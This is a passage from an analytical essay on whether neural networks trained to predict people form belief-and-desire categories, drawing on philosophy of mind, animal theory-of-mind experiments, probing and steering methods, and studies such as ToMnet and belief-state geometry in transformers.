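Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, bases a similar conclusion on the training task. A network trained on people's writing has to predict their mistakes, which is harder than making them. Some text is even harder to predict. If a web page gives the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes themselves, its author only had to multiply, but the network has to factor the product. A writer may also spend an hour on a verse that the network must predict in a fixed number of steps. Yudkowsky concludes that the task is harder than being human and different from it, so it would be surprising if a network solved it by thinking as people do.

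As a later reviewer of the essay observed, how a network thinks depends on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder. The reviewer also noted that the examples show that the training task is prediction, while the title is a claim about what the trained network is. Another critic argued that human brains also try to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report, so prediction alone doesn't distinguish networks from people. Networks and people differ in their data, architecture and limits, and these differences could push a network towards human methods or away from them. A network with limited resources would usually waste them by trying to predict someone's random slips, but the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake may often be to reproduce the process that causes it.

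Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that such networks are predictors and that we should expect them to think in ways very unlike people. But he asked whether a model's most useful thinking goes into working out what a person will say or happens through that prediction, by following the person's reasoning. The training task doesn't settle this. For example, a model could predict how a news story will turn out directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step and take that person's conclusion. If the second method gives better answers, then some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

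Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, since the model has a great deal of unspoken knowledge about news stories but also benefits from human reasoning. A model near the limit of what is possible would gain almost nothing from copying people. He expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that limit, so the question would remain empirical in the meantime.

Working through a person's reasoning and predicting its result directly could lead a model to different concepts of people. Suppose a model has to predict the culprit in a detective novel. If it works through the detective's reasoning, it has to keep track of motives, alibis and what each suspect knew, because the detective's next step depends on them. If it predicts the culprit directly, it can use any helpful clue, such as how early a character appears or how harmless the author makes them seem. The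 model might represent the same suspect in both ways and use whichever suits the sentence it has to predict.

Text prediction also rewards some distinctions that people hardly ever need. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023) gives the example of the word "tree". The network receives it as four different tokens, depending on whether it has a capital letter and whether a space precedes it, while the word's different meanings share those tokens. When there are several ways of saying the same thing, the network also has to predict which wording is more likely, and by how much. For example, an angry woman might write "I'm furious" or "I am furious". The network might therefore categorize people's typing habits in as much detail as their feelings. Such categories would be predictor-relative, although the network has no aim beyond prediction.

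### If folk psychology is false

A predictor that needs accuracy might also abandon human concepts for better ones. Churchland treats folk psychology as an empirical theory with its own laws. One is that if someone wants p, believes that q would lead to p, and can bring about q, then they will bring about q unless they have a conflicting desire or prefer another strategy. He compares this to the law that a mass m under a force f accelerates at f/m. The folk law relates propositions rather than numbers, but it too makes a claim about the world that could be false. His eliminative materialism is the thesis that folk psychology is so defective that a completed neuroscience will replace it without preserving its categories.

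Churchland points out that folk psychology leaves much unexplained, including sleep, mental illness, memory, differences in intelligence and the ability to catch a ball on the run. It describes learning as the handling of beliefs, but infants have to learn to handle beliefs in the first place. He also argues that the theory has stagnated, since people today explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did and have stopped applying it to the wind and the sea, which they once thought capable of anger. Finally, folk psychology doesn't fit with biology and neuroscience, which fit well with each other. He concludes only that we must take the possibility of its elimination seriously.

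To illustrate what might replace it, he imagines a science that describes a person's state as a four- or five-dimensional solid. A sentence the person confidently accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of this solid. It would carry some real information, as a shadow does, but leave out most of what determines the person's thoughts and behaviour.

Churchland was writing about scientists, so applying his argument to trained predictors requires two further premises. The better theory must improve the predictions that training rewards, and the training data must contain enough information to find it. Both premises are doubtful for text. Churchland himself calls people's success in predicting one another remarkable, and many of his examples are things a language model seldom has to explain. A model can predict that a character will fall asleep without knowing what sleep is for. But mental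 illness and differences in intelligence affect what people write, so a network could benefit from categories for them that have no everyday names.

Yudkowsky argued in the essay hosted by MIRI that words only trace our real thoughts and that the deeper parts aren't available for a network to imitate. He meant this as an obstacle to building a powerful system purely by imitating people, but it is also an obstacle to finding the categories Churchland hoped for by training on text. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a hypothetical network that predicts series of brain scans instead of text. Such a network would have a much better chance of finding those categories than one trained only on novels.

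Other philosophers reject the first step. *In Defence of Folk Psychology* argues that we could not discover that beliefs and desires don't exist, as we did with phlogiston and the luminiferous ether. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, deny that a belief is a relation between a person and some object. They take "believes that the bus is running" as one complex description of the person. If they are right, someone could fit the description even if neuroscientists found nothing like a sentence in her brain. We could then keep the categories of folk psychology even after discovering that many of its laws are wrong. A predictor might also keep them while learning better rules for how people act on their beliefs and desires.

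*Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggests that most of a very capable network might use unfamiliar categories to work out what will happen, while a smaller part uses human-like ones to predict people. For example, people use some rule to decide what counts as a tree, and a good enough fake can satisfy it. To predict what people will do, the network has to learn that rule, including its flaws.

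The same applies to anger. To predict whether witnesses will describe a man as angry, a network has to learn that they often mistake a loud voice for anger. It may need a more accurate concept of anger to predict whether he will hit someone. The essay's author hopes that the two schemes will be easy to translate into each other, but expects them to grow further apart as networks become more capable.

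### Limited capacity and the taxi seller

A predictor with little capacity can't keep two schemes, and may not even have room for one. What it leaves out then depends on its purpose. The following invented example is simple enough to work out in full.

One of four people, each equally likely, walks into a hotel lobby. Anna and Ben want to go out, while Clara and Dan want to stay in. Anna and Clara think the bus is running, and Ben and Dan think it isn't. The predictor can store one bit about the person, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

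Suppose first that the receptionist will ask whether the bus is running and whether the person wants to go out, and the predictor must forecast the two answers separately. Each answer has one bit of uncertainty, for a total of two. Storing the person's belief about the bus settles the first answer and saves one bit, and storing their desire to go out does the same for the second.

The predictor could instead store whether the person would buy a taxi ride, which is true only of Ben, who wants to go out and thinks there is no bus. The stored answer is yes a quarter of the time, and both forecasts are then certain. Otherwise the person is Anna, Clara or Dan. Two of these three think the bus is running and one wants to go out, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each forecast. The average uncertainty remaining is 0.75 × 2 × 0.918, or about 1.38 bits, so the taxi category removes only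 0.62 bits.

Now suppose the predictor works for a taxi firm. Making an offer costs 1, and a sale brings in 3. With the taxi category, the firm makes an offer only to Ben and earns 2 a quarter of the time, or 0.50 per person who walks in. With the belief category, it makes offers to Ben and Dan, and Dan refuses. It spends an average of 0.50 per person and takes in 0.75, so it earns 0.25. With the desire category, it earns the same, because it makes the wasted offer to Anna instead of Dan.

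| What the predictor stores | Bits saved on the two answers | Earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the bus | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Desire to go out | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Would buy a taxi ride | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Both belief and desire (two bits) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

If a predictor can store only one bit about each person, the category that best forecasts their answers is less useful for selling rides than the other category. With two bits, it can store both the belief and the desire and work out who will buy, so it no longer has to choose. On this account, larger networks should have less need for categories that serve only one purpose.

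The taxi category would be useful even to a predictor that sells nothing. If its only task were to forecast taxi sales, it would start with 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each person. Knowing whether the person was in the taxi category would remove all of it, while knowing only the person's belief or only their desire would remove 0.31 bits. A small network trained only on sales records, and only for accuracy, might therefore learn the taxi category.

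The advantage of belief and desire also depends on forecasting the two answers separately. A language model normally reads the first answer before predicting the second, and then any category that divides the four people into two pairs saves 1 bit. One such category puts Anna, who says yes twice, with Dan, who says no twice, because each gives the same answer to both questions. People wouldn't ordinarily be grouped this way, but the category would help the model as much as knowing their beliefs. Extra capacity doesn't guarantee human categories either. With two bits, a predictor could give each of the four people an arbitrary label and learn separately what each label implies.

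Storing belief and desire has a clearer advantage when circumstances change. Suppose the bus company cancels the evening service and everyone reads the notice. Anna and Ben will now both buy a ride. A predictor that stores belief and desire can update the belief and apply the same rule, so the firm makes offers to both and earns 1.00 per person. A predictor with the old taxi category still identifies Ben, but it can't distinguish Anna from Clara and Dan. If the firm made offers to all three, it would pay 3 and take in 3. Its earnings therefore stay at 0.50 until the predictor has relearned who buys. A predictor with four arbitrary labels would also have to relearn which labels go with a sale.

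This makes it useful for a base model to represent beliefs and desires separately, because its training text describes people in many different circumstances. Keeping them separate might be less useful for a model later trained for reward in one narrow job. Experiments on reward-trained models can test this.

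## What observations could tell the answers apart

Correct predictions about people are compatible with many different sets of categories. Suppose one predictor stores what each hotel guest believes and wants, and another gives each guest an arbitrary label. The two make the same forecasts at least until circumstances change, such as when the bus company cancels the evening service. Before then, nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which predictor had made them. Psychologists who study animals have argued about the consequences of this problem for more than a century.

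### Clever Hans and the apes

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner thought the horse could calculate, and a commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Pfungst concluded that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

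The horse Clever Hans predicted something about people, since he stopped tapping when they expected him to. A category such as "the head has moved up" explains his success as well as knowledge of the number the questioner had in mind. Pfungst could find that out only by testing cases where the head movement and the number, which normally go together, did not match.

Research on chimpanzees has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes an experiment from 2000 in which Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one. The subordinate tended to take food that a barrier hid from its rival. It may have understood what the rival could see, or it may have followed a rule that rivals go for food when there is a clear straight line from their eyes to it. Researchers call the difficulty of deciding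 between such explanations the logical problem.

Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* describes the philosopher Robert Lurz's method for explaining animal behaviour without mindreading. It applies to any claim that an animal predicts another's behaviour by attributing a mental state to it. The animal must base that attribution on something it can observe. The method replaces the mental state with those observations, and the new explanation makes the same prediction. According to *Mindreading Animals*, a review of Lurz's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued that this works for all existing lines of research on apes, monkeys, dolphins and the crow family.

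Lurz designed an experiment to which his own recipe should not apply. A chimpanzee learns that its rival takes yellow bananas but ignores orange ones, which are fake, and that a red barrier makes yellow things look orange. If the chimpanzee can attribute appearances to the rival, it should expect the rival to ignore a real yellow banana behind the red barrier. Buckner replies that the chimpanzee could group yellow things behind red barriers with orange things in the open, and expect rivals to treat both the same way.

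Buckner objects that the same recipe would show that nobody has a concept of a cow, only of a combination of looks, sounds and smells, because that is how people recognise cows. He concludes that the two sides disagree about what it takes to represent something, and that better experiments alone won't settle it. Povinelli (2020) is more pessimistic in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* He argues that an animal that reasons about mental states must also represent the visible things it infers them from, and that representations of visible things are enough to explain every result so far.

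### The barrier experiment

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested letting an animal find out for itself that it can see through one pair of goggles and not through another, then showing it someone else wearing them. The animal has never seen how anyone behaves in those goggles, so it can't have learned a rule about what their wearers do.

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tried a version of this with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. An experimenter showed each ape a white cloth barrier for about five minutes, holding food and other objects beside it and then behind it. For 24 of the apes, the cloth was a mesh they could see through from close up. The other 23 had an opaque cloth that looked identical from a distance.

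Later, all the apes watched the same video while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An actor watches an ape-like character hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The actor comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks he saw nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to try the box where he last saw the object. An ape that thinks he saw everything has no reason to expect him to choose one box over the other.

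The researchers scored each ape by subtracting the time it looked at the second box from the time it looked at the first and dividing by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for four seconds and the second for one would score 0.6. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked significantly longer at the first box, while the others showed no clear preference. A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.033). All the apes watched the same video, so a rule about the actor's movements can't explain the difference.

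The evidence is limited. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, and 13 of those 30 were in the opaque group. The groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues also left out trials with a black barrier, which had frightened one chimpanzee and was harder to see through. But they report that the apes that had been through those trials behaved no differently in the white-barrier trials.

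There are also doubts about the method, which comes from research on infants. The study that the ape design follows tested only 20 two-year-olds, according to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. The Stanford entry lists several failures to replicate such findings. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, a much larger collaborative study, found that where 703 adults looked clearly depended on whether a person knew something or not. The results for 521 toddlers were less conclusive.

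Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, object that the apes didn't need an idea of seeing. The apes could have learned whether the cloth blocks the line between an animal and an object, and applied this to the actor. In their example, an ape views an empty frame from the side and could work out that nothing in the frame stands between a man and a banana without thinking about what the man sees. Kano and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, still call such tests the best available. They argue that a screen is opaque only to a visual system looking from a particular position, so the animal must learn something about vision.

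Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 dogs on similar tasks. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen when they wanted to watch the experimenter, so most had learned where it was. But the dogs didn't use this knowledge to work out what she could see. This failure needn't mean that dogs lack the concept. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* found no sign that human adults spontaneously tracked beliefs in a comparable set-up, and suggests that applying one's own experience to someone else may take too much effort.

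An ape that attributes seeing may still not attribute beliefs. Kano and colleagues discuss the possibility that it only records where the actor last encountered the object. Such a record would predict the actor's behavior as well as a concept of belief when he is wrong about a location, but not when he is wrong about what something is, for example if he takes the two sides of one toy for two different toys. A trained predictor could likewise have a category that gives the same predictions as belief in most cases but not in all of them.

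### Probes and control tasks

Researchers can record all of a neural network's internal activity, change any part of it, and train copies on different data or for different goals, none of which they can do with an ape. This weakens Povinelli's objection, because they can leave every cue in a story as it is and change only the internal state that may represent a character's belief.

*LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* (Flórez Sánchez, 2025) describes a dispute over replacing human participants with language models. Some researchers trust a model if its answers match human data. Others also want to know how the model reached its answers, because a flawed procedure can give correct results. Matching answers may be enough to pilot a survey, but we can't tell from them which categories the model used.

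A probe can seem to find belief in a network that doesn't sort people by belief. In the example of the four hotel guests, Anna and Clara think the bus is running, Ben and Dan don't, and only Ben would buy a taxi ride. If a network stores only who would buy, a probe for belief can label Ben "no bus" and everyone else "bus". It will be wrong only about Dan, so it will score 75 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

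To catch this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and compares the scores. Here the control could group Anna with Dan and Ben with Clara. The table gives the best possible scores for a simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's numbers and applies a cut-off.

| What the network stores | Belief | Arbitrary pairs |
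|---|---|---|
| Who would buy a taxi ride | 75% | 75% |
| One unit for each guest, active only for that guest | 100% | 100% |
| Belief and desire, as two separate numbers | 100% | 75% |

The perfect score for belief in the second row means little, because the probe can learn any grouping of the guests equally well. In the third row, belief is easier to read than the arbitrary pairs, which suggests that the network itself makes this distinction. A more flexible probe could combine the two numbers and get the arbitrary pairs right as well, so the comparison works only if the probe is simple.

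Control tasks don't help when a meaningful cue correlates with belief. If the woman in the keys story is always out of the room when she misses the move, a probe for her belief may be detecting where she was. The researcher also needs stories in which she was outside but watched through the window, or was in the room but asleep. Real people are harder to study because nobody has a record of their true beliefs. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, argue that without such a record, one can't distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has only learned something that correlates with them. They therefore use simulated pedestrians, whose beliefs they set themselves.

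### Steering, similarity and unlabelled features

Steering tests whether the network uses what a probe finds, but a single changed prediction can mislead. If researchers make the woman "know" that the keys are by the door, and the model then predicts that she goes there, they may only have made the word "door" more likely. A better test is whether the model's other predictions change to match. It should predict that she won't ask where the keys are, that she will be surprised if they aren't by the door, and that she will stay where she is if she no longer wants to go out, even though she knows where they are. Researchers also need to try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a network's output. Even a successful result shows only that the network can use the altered state, which may be one it would never enter while reading an ordinary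 story.

Comparing similarity structures can show how a network arranges its categories. For each of the 190 pairs among twenty emotions, researchers can measure how far apart the network places the two emotions, ask people how different they are, and check whether the two measures correlate. This method would distinguish two of the networks in the table, even though a probe can recover belief perfectly from both. One has a unit for each guest, so all four guests are equally far apart. The other stores belief and desire as two numbers, so Anna is closer to Ben and Clara, who each share one attitude with her, than to Dan, who shares neither.

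A high overall match can hide large differences. If people and the network both separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, their answers will agree for many of the 190 pairs, even if the network hardly distinguishes fear from grief. Researchers should also check how well the answers match when both emotions in a pair are unpleasant. The choice of items also limits the findings, because researchers who give the network only English emotion words can't discover a category that English has no word for.

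With unlabelled features, the researcher doesn't choose the categories in advance. A common method trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at which texts make each component active. One component might be active when someone in the text has just learned that they were wrong, and another when someone is about to ask for help.

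People can reintroduce human categories when they name the components. Someone who reads twenty passages about shouting may label a component "anger" even if it also responds to football crowds. Researchers can test the label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the component. An autoencoder with more components may also split one anger component into several. Researchers choose the number of components, so the split reflects their choice as well as the network's own categories.

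### Five tests

Researchers can use these tools in five tests on which the three answers make different predictions.

| Test | Folk-psychological | Accurate non-folk | Predictor-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do unlabelled features match mental terms? | Mostly | Only where the terms pick out real causes of behaviour | Only where the terms suit the predictor's limits, actions or goals |
| Do errors match those of human observers? | Yes, including systematic mistakes | No, it avoids many of their mistakes | Errors depend on what it can't store or has no use for |
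| Does a state learned in one task serve in another? | Yes, where people would use the same mental term | Yes, where the same real cause is at work | Only where both tasks need the same distinction |
| What happens if the goal changes and the data stay fixed? | Categories stay, though their use may change | Categories stay, though their use may change | Categories change |
| What happens if mental vocabulary goes and behaviour stays fixed? | Categories weaken if they came from the words, and stay if they came from behaviour | Categories stay | Little change, unless predicting those words was part of the task |

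Matching features to mental terms requires a rule for what counts as a match. A feature that responds to both anger and impatience would count as anger under a loose rule but not under a strict one. Features that match no mental term favour the accurate answer if they improve predictions of what people do across many situations, and the predictor-relative answer if they matter only for one goal.

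Comparing errors requires cases in which observers are wrong and the researcher knows the truth. The researcher must also ask the model about the person being observed, not only about what observers will say. A model that predicts that witnesses will call a loud man angry when he isn't shares their mistake only if it also expects him to behave like an angry man. People and models also need to be tested under the same conditions. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, warns against measuring machines by an inflated picture of human thought. He gives the example of networks that confidently label meaningless-looking images as objects. These errors seem less alien when people have to choose from a fixed list of labels, because they can often guess which one the network chose.

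The reuse test resembles a criterion by the psychologist Andrew Whiten, who treats a mental state as an intervening variable that links many cues to many actions. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner consider this criterion the closest thing to a proposal that both sides of the animal dispute could accept. Suppose four cues show that someone knows where the food is, and this knowledge affects five kinds of behaviour. An animal with a separate rule for each combination needs 20 rules. With a single state in the middle, it needs nine links, four leading in and five out. If it then links a fifth cue to that state, it can immediately predict all five behaviours from the new cue. The same would hold for a network, but the middle state could be a folk-psychological category or a more accurate one, so reuse can't decide between them.

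Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same records of hotel guests, one to predict what the guests say and the other to sell them taxi rides. This would change the goal while keeping the data fixed. Ordinary reward training doesn't keep the data fixed, because the model's actions affect what it sees next. If the network had enough capacity to represent all the categories at once, finding no difference between the copies would be only weak evidence that the goal doesn't matter.

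Mental vocabulary is easy to remove from a narrator's comments. Someone preparing the training text can delete "she thought the keys were in the drawer" and keep "she opened the drawer". But if the woman says "I thought they were in the drawer", her words are part of her behaviour, and deleting them changes the data the test is supposed to hold fixed. The test is therefore cleaner with records of movements or purchases than with conversation.

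### Which tests researchers have run on large models

Researchers have made the most progress on comparing models' errors with people's. They have asked large language models to predict people's choices and interpret their actions, then compared the answers with those of human participants.

Researchers have run the feature and reuse tests only in part. Sparse autoencoders have produced features from large models that seem to correspond to emotions and other mental states, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a model's full set of features for people with everyday mental vocabulary and worked out what the unmatched features do. Some studies start from human terms instead, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotions. Researchers have tested reuse by checking whether probes and steering for belief carry over between kinds of question, mostly about short stories with a similar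 structure. A much harder test would be whether they carry over from such stories to a negotiation or a medical history.

The other two tests don't seem to have been run cleanly on a large model. Post-training changes both the goal and the data, so if a model's categories differ before and after it, either change could be the cause. Removing mental vocabulary would mean training a large model from scratch on filtered text, which would be very expensive. Changing the wording of a test story is far cheaper, but the model has already learned from millions of sentences about what people think and want.

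## Small networks trained on agents whose mental states are known

Nobody has a record of real people's beliefs, so researchers can test predictors on simulated agents instead. The experimenter programs an agent to seek a particular object and see only a limited distance, trains a network to predict what the agent will do, and compares what the network stores with what the agent's program contains. The experimenter can also make two agents that differ in a single respect, such as how far they see, and check whether the network distinguishes them.

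### ToMnet

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a predictor trained on agents moving around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. ToMnet has three neural networks. A character network condenses an agent's past behaviour into a short list of numbers, and a mental-state network does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction network uses both lists and the current grid to forecast the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

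In one experiment, each agent planned the best route to the object that gave it the most reward. When the researchers limited ToMnet's summary of each agent's character to two numbers, the summaries were grouped by the agents' favourite object, although ToMnet was given no labels for what any agent wanted. Learning to predict the agents had produced a representation of a simple form of desire, in a world where there was little else to learn about an agent.

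The researchers then used agents that were themselves neural networks trained for reward. Some were blind and relied on memory, some could see the 5 by 5 squares around them but remembered nothing, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet needed a longer summary of eight numbers to predict these agents, and the researchers could hardly make out any structure in it. When they penalised the summary for the information it held, ToMnet used two numbers for the kind of agent and two for its favourite object, and left the other four unused. It also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

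Limited capacity favoured a category that suited only one purpose in the taxi example, but it had nearly the opposite effect here, probably because kind and preference varied independently and ToMnet had to predict several sorts of behaviour. The two groups of wall-followers are also a small example of an accurate non-folk representation, since the wall an agent follows determines where it goes but is neither a belief nor a desire.

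To study false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must say where Sally will look for something that Anne moved while Sally was away. Each agent had to visit a marked square before collecting its favourite object. When it arrived, the objects had a one-in-ten chance of swapping places. An agent that could see the swap changed course, while one that couldn't went to the object's old location. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, including the swap, yet it predicted that swaps out of the agent's sight would affect the agent's next move much less than swaps in view. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps.

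ToMnet didn't learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. Its predictions could therefore have the kind of explanation that Lurz's recipe produces for animals. ToMnet may have learned that agents respond less to distant things, without representing what the agents believe. If so, its rule was fairly flexible, because ToMnet adjusted its predictions to each agent's past behaviour when the researchers mixed agents with different fields of view.

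The researchers had to give ToMnet labels before it could report agents' beliefs directly. They trained the agents to output their beliefs about where each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict these outputs. Its summaries then separated blind agents and agents with a 3 by 3 view from the rest, but did not separate agents with a 7 by 7 view from those with a 9 by 9 view. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that past behaviour contained little evidence of this difference, or that recording it would have done little to improve ToMnet's predictions. Only the second explanation would make the merged category predictor-relative in an interesting sense, because any predictor would merge two kinds of agent that it had no evidence to tell apart.

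### Beliefs about beliefs

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested whether a network that learns only about beliefs can also work out beliefs about beliefs. They trained a language model with about 370 million parameters entirely on written Sally-Anne stories. In each story, four to six characters enter a room, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. The training questions all had the form "Where does Jack think the ball is?" The researchers then asked the model questions such as "Where does Jack think Oliver thinks the ball is?"

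In the simplest stories, with four characters and three containers, the network correctly answered almost all questions of the kind it was trained on. It scored 78.7 per cent on questions about beliefs about beliefs, and 69.3 per cent on questions about beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Guessing a container at random would score 33.3 per cent. Wang and Wang conclude that the ability to handle nested beliefs emerged spontaneously.

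Random guessing is too low a standard, however, because a network could do almost exactly as well on the simplest stories by ignoring Oliver and always giving Jack's own belief about where the ball is. If Jack was still in the room when Oliver left, the correct answer is where Oliver thinks the ball is. Otherwise, under Wang and Wang's marking rule, it is where Jack thinks it is. Jack watches Oliver leave in only a third of the questions, so giving Jack's belief would be right in the other two thirds, and by luck in a third of the remainder. The total is 2/3 + 1/9, or 77.8 per cent.

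The same shortcut would score about 84 per cent in the stories with six characters and the fewest meetings between them, while the network scored 65.9. Wang and Wang report scores above 80 per cent for models with about a billion settings, but the shortcut would score 73 to 84 per cent with three containers, depending on the stories. The network may not be using this shortcut, but its scores don't show that it represents one character's view of another. A better measure would count only the questions the shortcut gets wrong.

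Wang and Wang also found that accuracy fell more from the trained questions to the first kind of nested question than from the first kind to the second. They compare this to children, for whom thinking about beliefs about beliefs is a major step. But the network was trained on only one form of question, so we would expect a large drop at the first unfamiliar form anyway.

### Building the categories in

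Doering and colleagues built the categories of belief and desire into their network. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or study. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. One part of the network estimates these preferences from past trips, and another estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open. The researchers trained both parts on the pedestrians' actual preferences and beliefs. A final part predicts the destination from these two estimates and the path so far, without direct access to the past trips.

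The table gives the percentage of destinations that each predictor got right when familiar pedestrians held combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training.

| Predictor | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Places the pedestrian visits most | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Network using the current path only | 25.8 | 42.5 |
| Network using the path and past trips | 26.3 | 41.3 |
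| The same, also trained on the true beliefs and desires | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| Network that must predict through beliefs and desires | 34.4 | 51.9 |
| Bayesian calculation that assumes near-shortest routes | 34.0 | 94.4 |

Explicit beliefs and desires seem to help, but the advantage isn't reliable. Another comparison used ordinary test trips and five training runs of each network. The network that could bypass the two estimates averaged 25.3 per cent, and the one that couldn't averaged 19.6 per cent. The networks were about equal when the researchers made false beliefs more common.

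The belief category also contributed little to the network's predictions. Removing it changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire category reduced accuracy much more. When the researchers changed the network's estimate so that a pedestrian's actual destination counted as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only about 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. When they gave the network the desires of someone looking for a different type of place, the predicted probability of places of that type rose by between 14 and 34 points.

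Doering and colleagues supplied the categories, so their experiment can't show whether a network would form them unprompted. It does suggest that a network trained only for accuracy in this world would have little reason to represent agents' beliefs, because those beliefs are usually true and seldom affect the destination. When the data contained more false beliefs, the network identified them better. Its score on a common measure, which reaches 1 only if the network finds every false belief and reports no others, rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. Stories may give a network more reason to represent beliefs than these walks do, since plots often depend on someone being mistaken.

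### What an ideal observer would store

Another line of research works out what a predictor would have to store to make the best possible predictions. It uses hidden Markov processes, which move between unobserved states and produce a visible symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats.

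The same process could describe a woman who takes the bus to work one day, walks the next, tosses a coin to choose between them on the third, and then repeats the cycle. Someone who knows her routine but not where she is in it would at first give each kind of day a probability of one third. If they then see her walk, today is twice as likely to be a walking day as a coin day, because she always walks on a walking day but only half the time on a coin day. Tomorrow is therefore a coin day with probability 2/3 and a bus day with probability 1/3.

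| What the predictor has seen | Tomorrow is a bus day | Walking day | Coin day | Chance of bus tomorrow | Chance of bus the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Walk | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Walk, then bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bus, then walk | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

In general, if ηᵢ is the probability of hidden state i, then after seeing symbol x the probability of state j is

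η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢ P(x, j | i) / Σₖ Σᵢ ηᵢ P(x, k | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process produces x and moves to state j when it starts in state i. Shai and colleagues call the full set of probabilities a belief state. Three rows of the table give the same chance of a bus tomorrow but different chances for the day after. A network that predicts only one day ahead still needs to keep these rows apart, because it will have to predict the following day too.

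The word "belief" is misleading here. The probabilities describe the predictor's uncertainty about the woman, who may know what day of her routine it is. If she lost count and thought a walking day was a bus day, her mistake would be one more hidden fact for the predictor to estimate. Finding belief states in a network therefore shows that it represents a person's beliefs only if the hidden states it estimates include what that person believes.

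Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences from such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The researchers found nearly the same fractal on a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activity. It emerged gradually during training and collapsed when they shuffled which sequence went with which point.

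A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same forecast for the next symbol. The distances between the ideal observer's belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's states, while differences in next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31 per cent. The network therefore stored more than it needed to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured what information the network's activity contained but didn't test whether the network used it to update its predictions.

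Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. Their transformers kept the probabilities about each agent in a separate part of the network's activity. When the researchers replaced one agent's part with the state from a different sequence, the network's forecast moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct forecast for the new combination. Some of the processes they tried did not allow such clean changes.

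Representing the agents separately takes fewer numbers. Suppose each of two agents has three hidden states and the predictor must also track one agent's last action, which has two possible values. There are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, and their probabilities require 17 numbers because they must add up to 1. If the predictor represents one agent's three states separately from the other's six combinations of state and action, it needs only 2 + 5 = 7 numbers. This modestly supports the compression argument, since limited space favors representing two people as two separate things. But the separation can fail when the predictor receives only a coarse record of what the agents do, and a written story is a very coarse record of what people do.

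Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence of two kinds of events, however it arose, can be described as two agents responding to each other. A predictor could describe the weather and the price of umbrellas this way, so such a description doesn't show that two minds produced the data. How much space it saves depends on how simple the two agents are.

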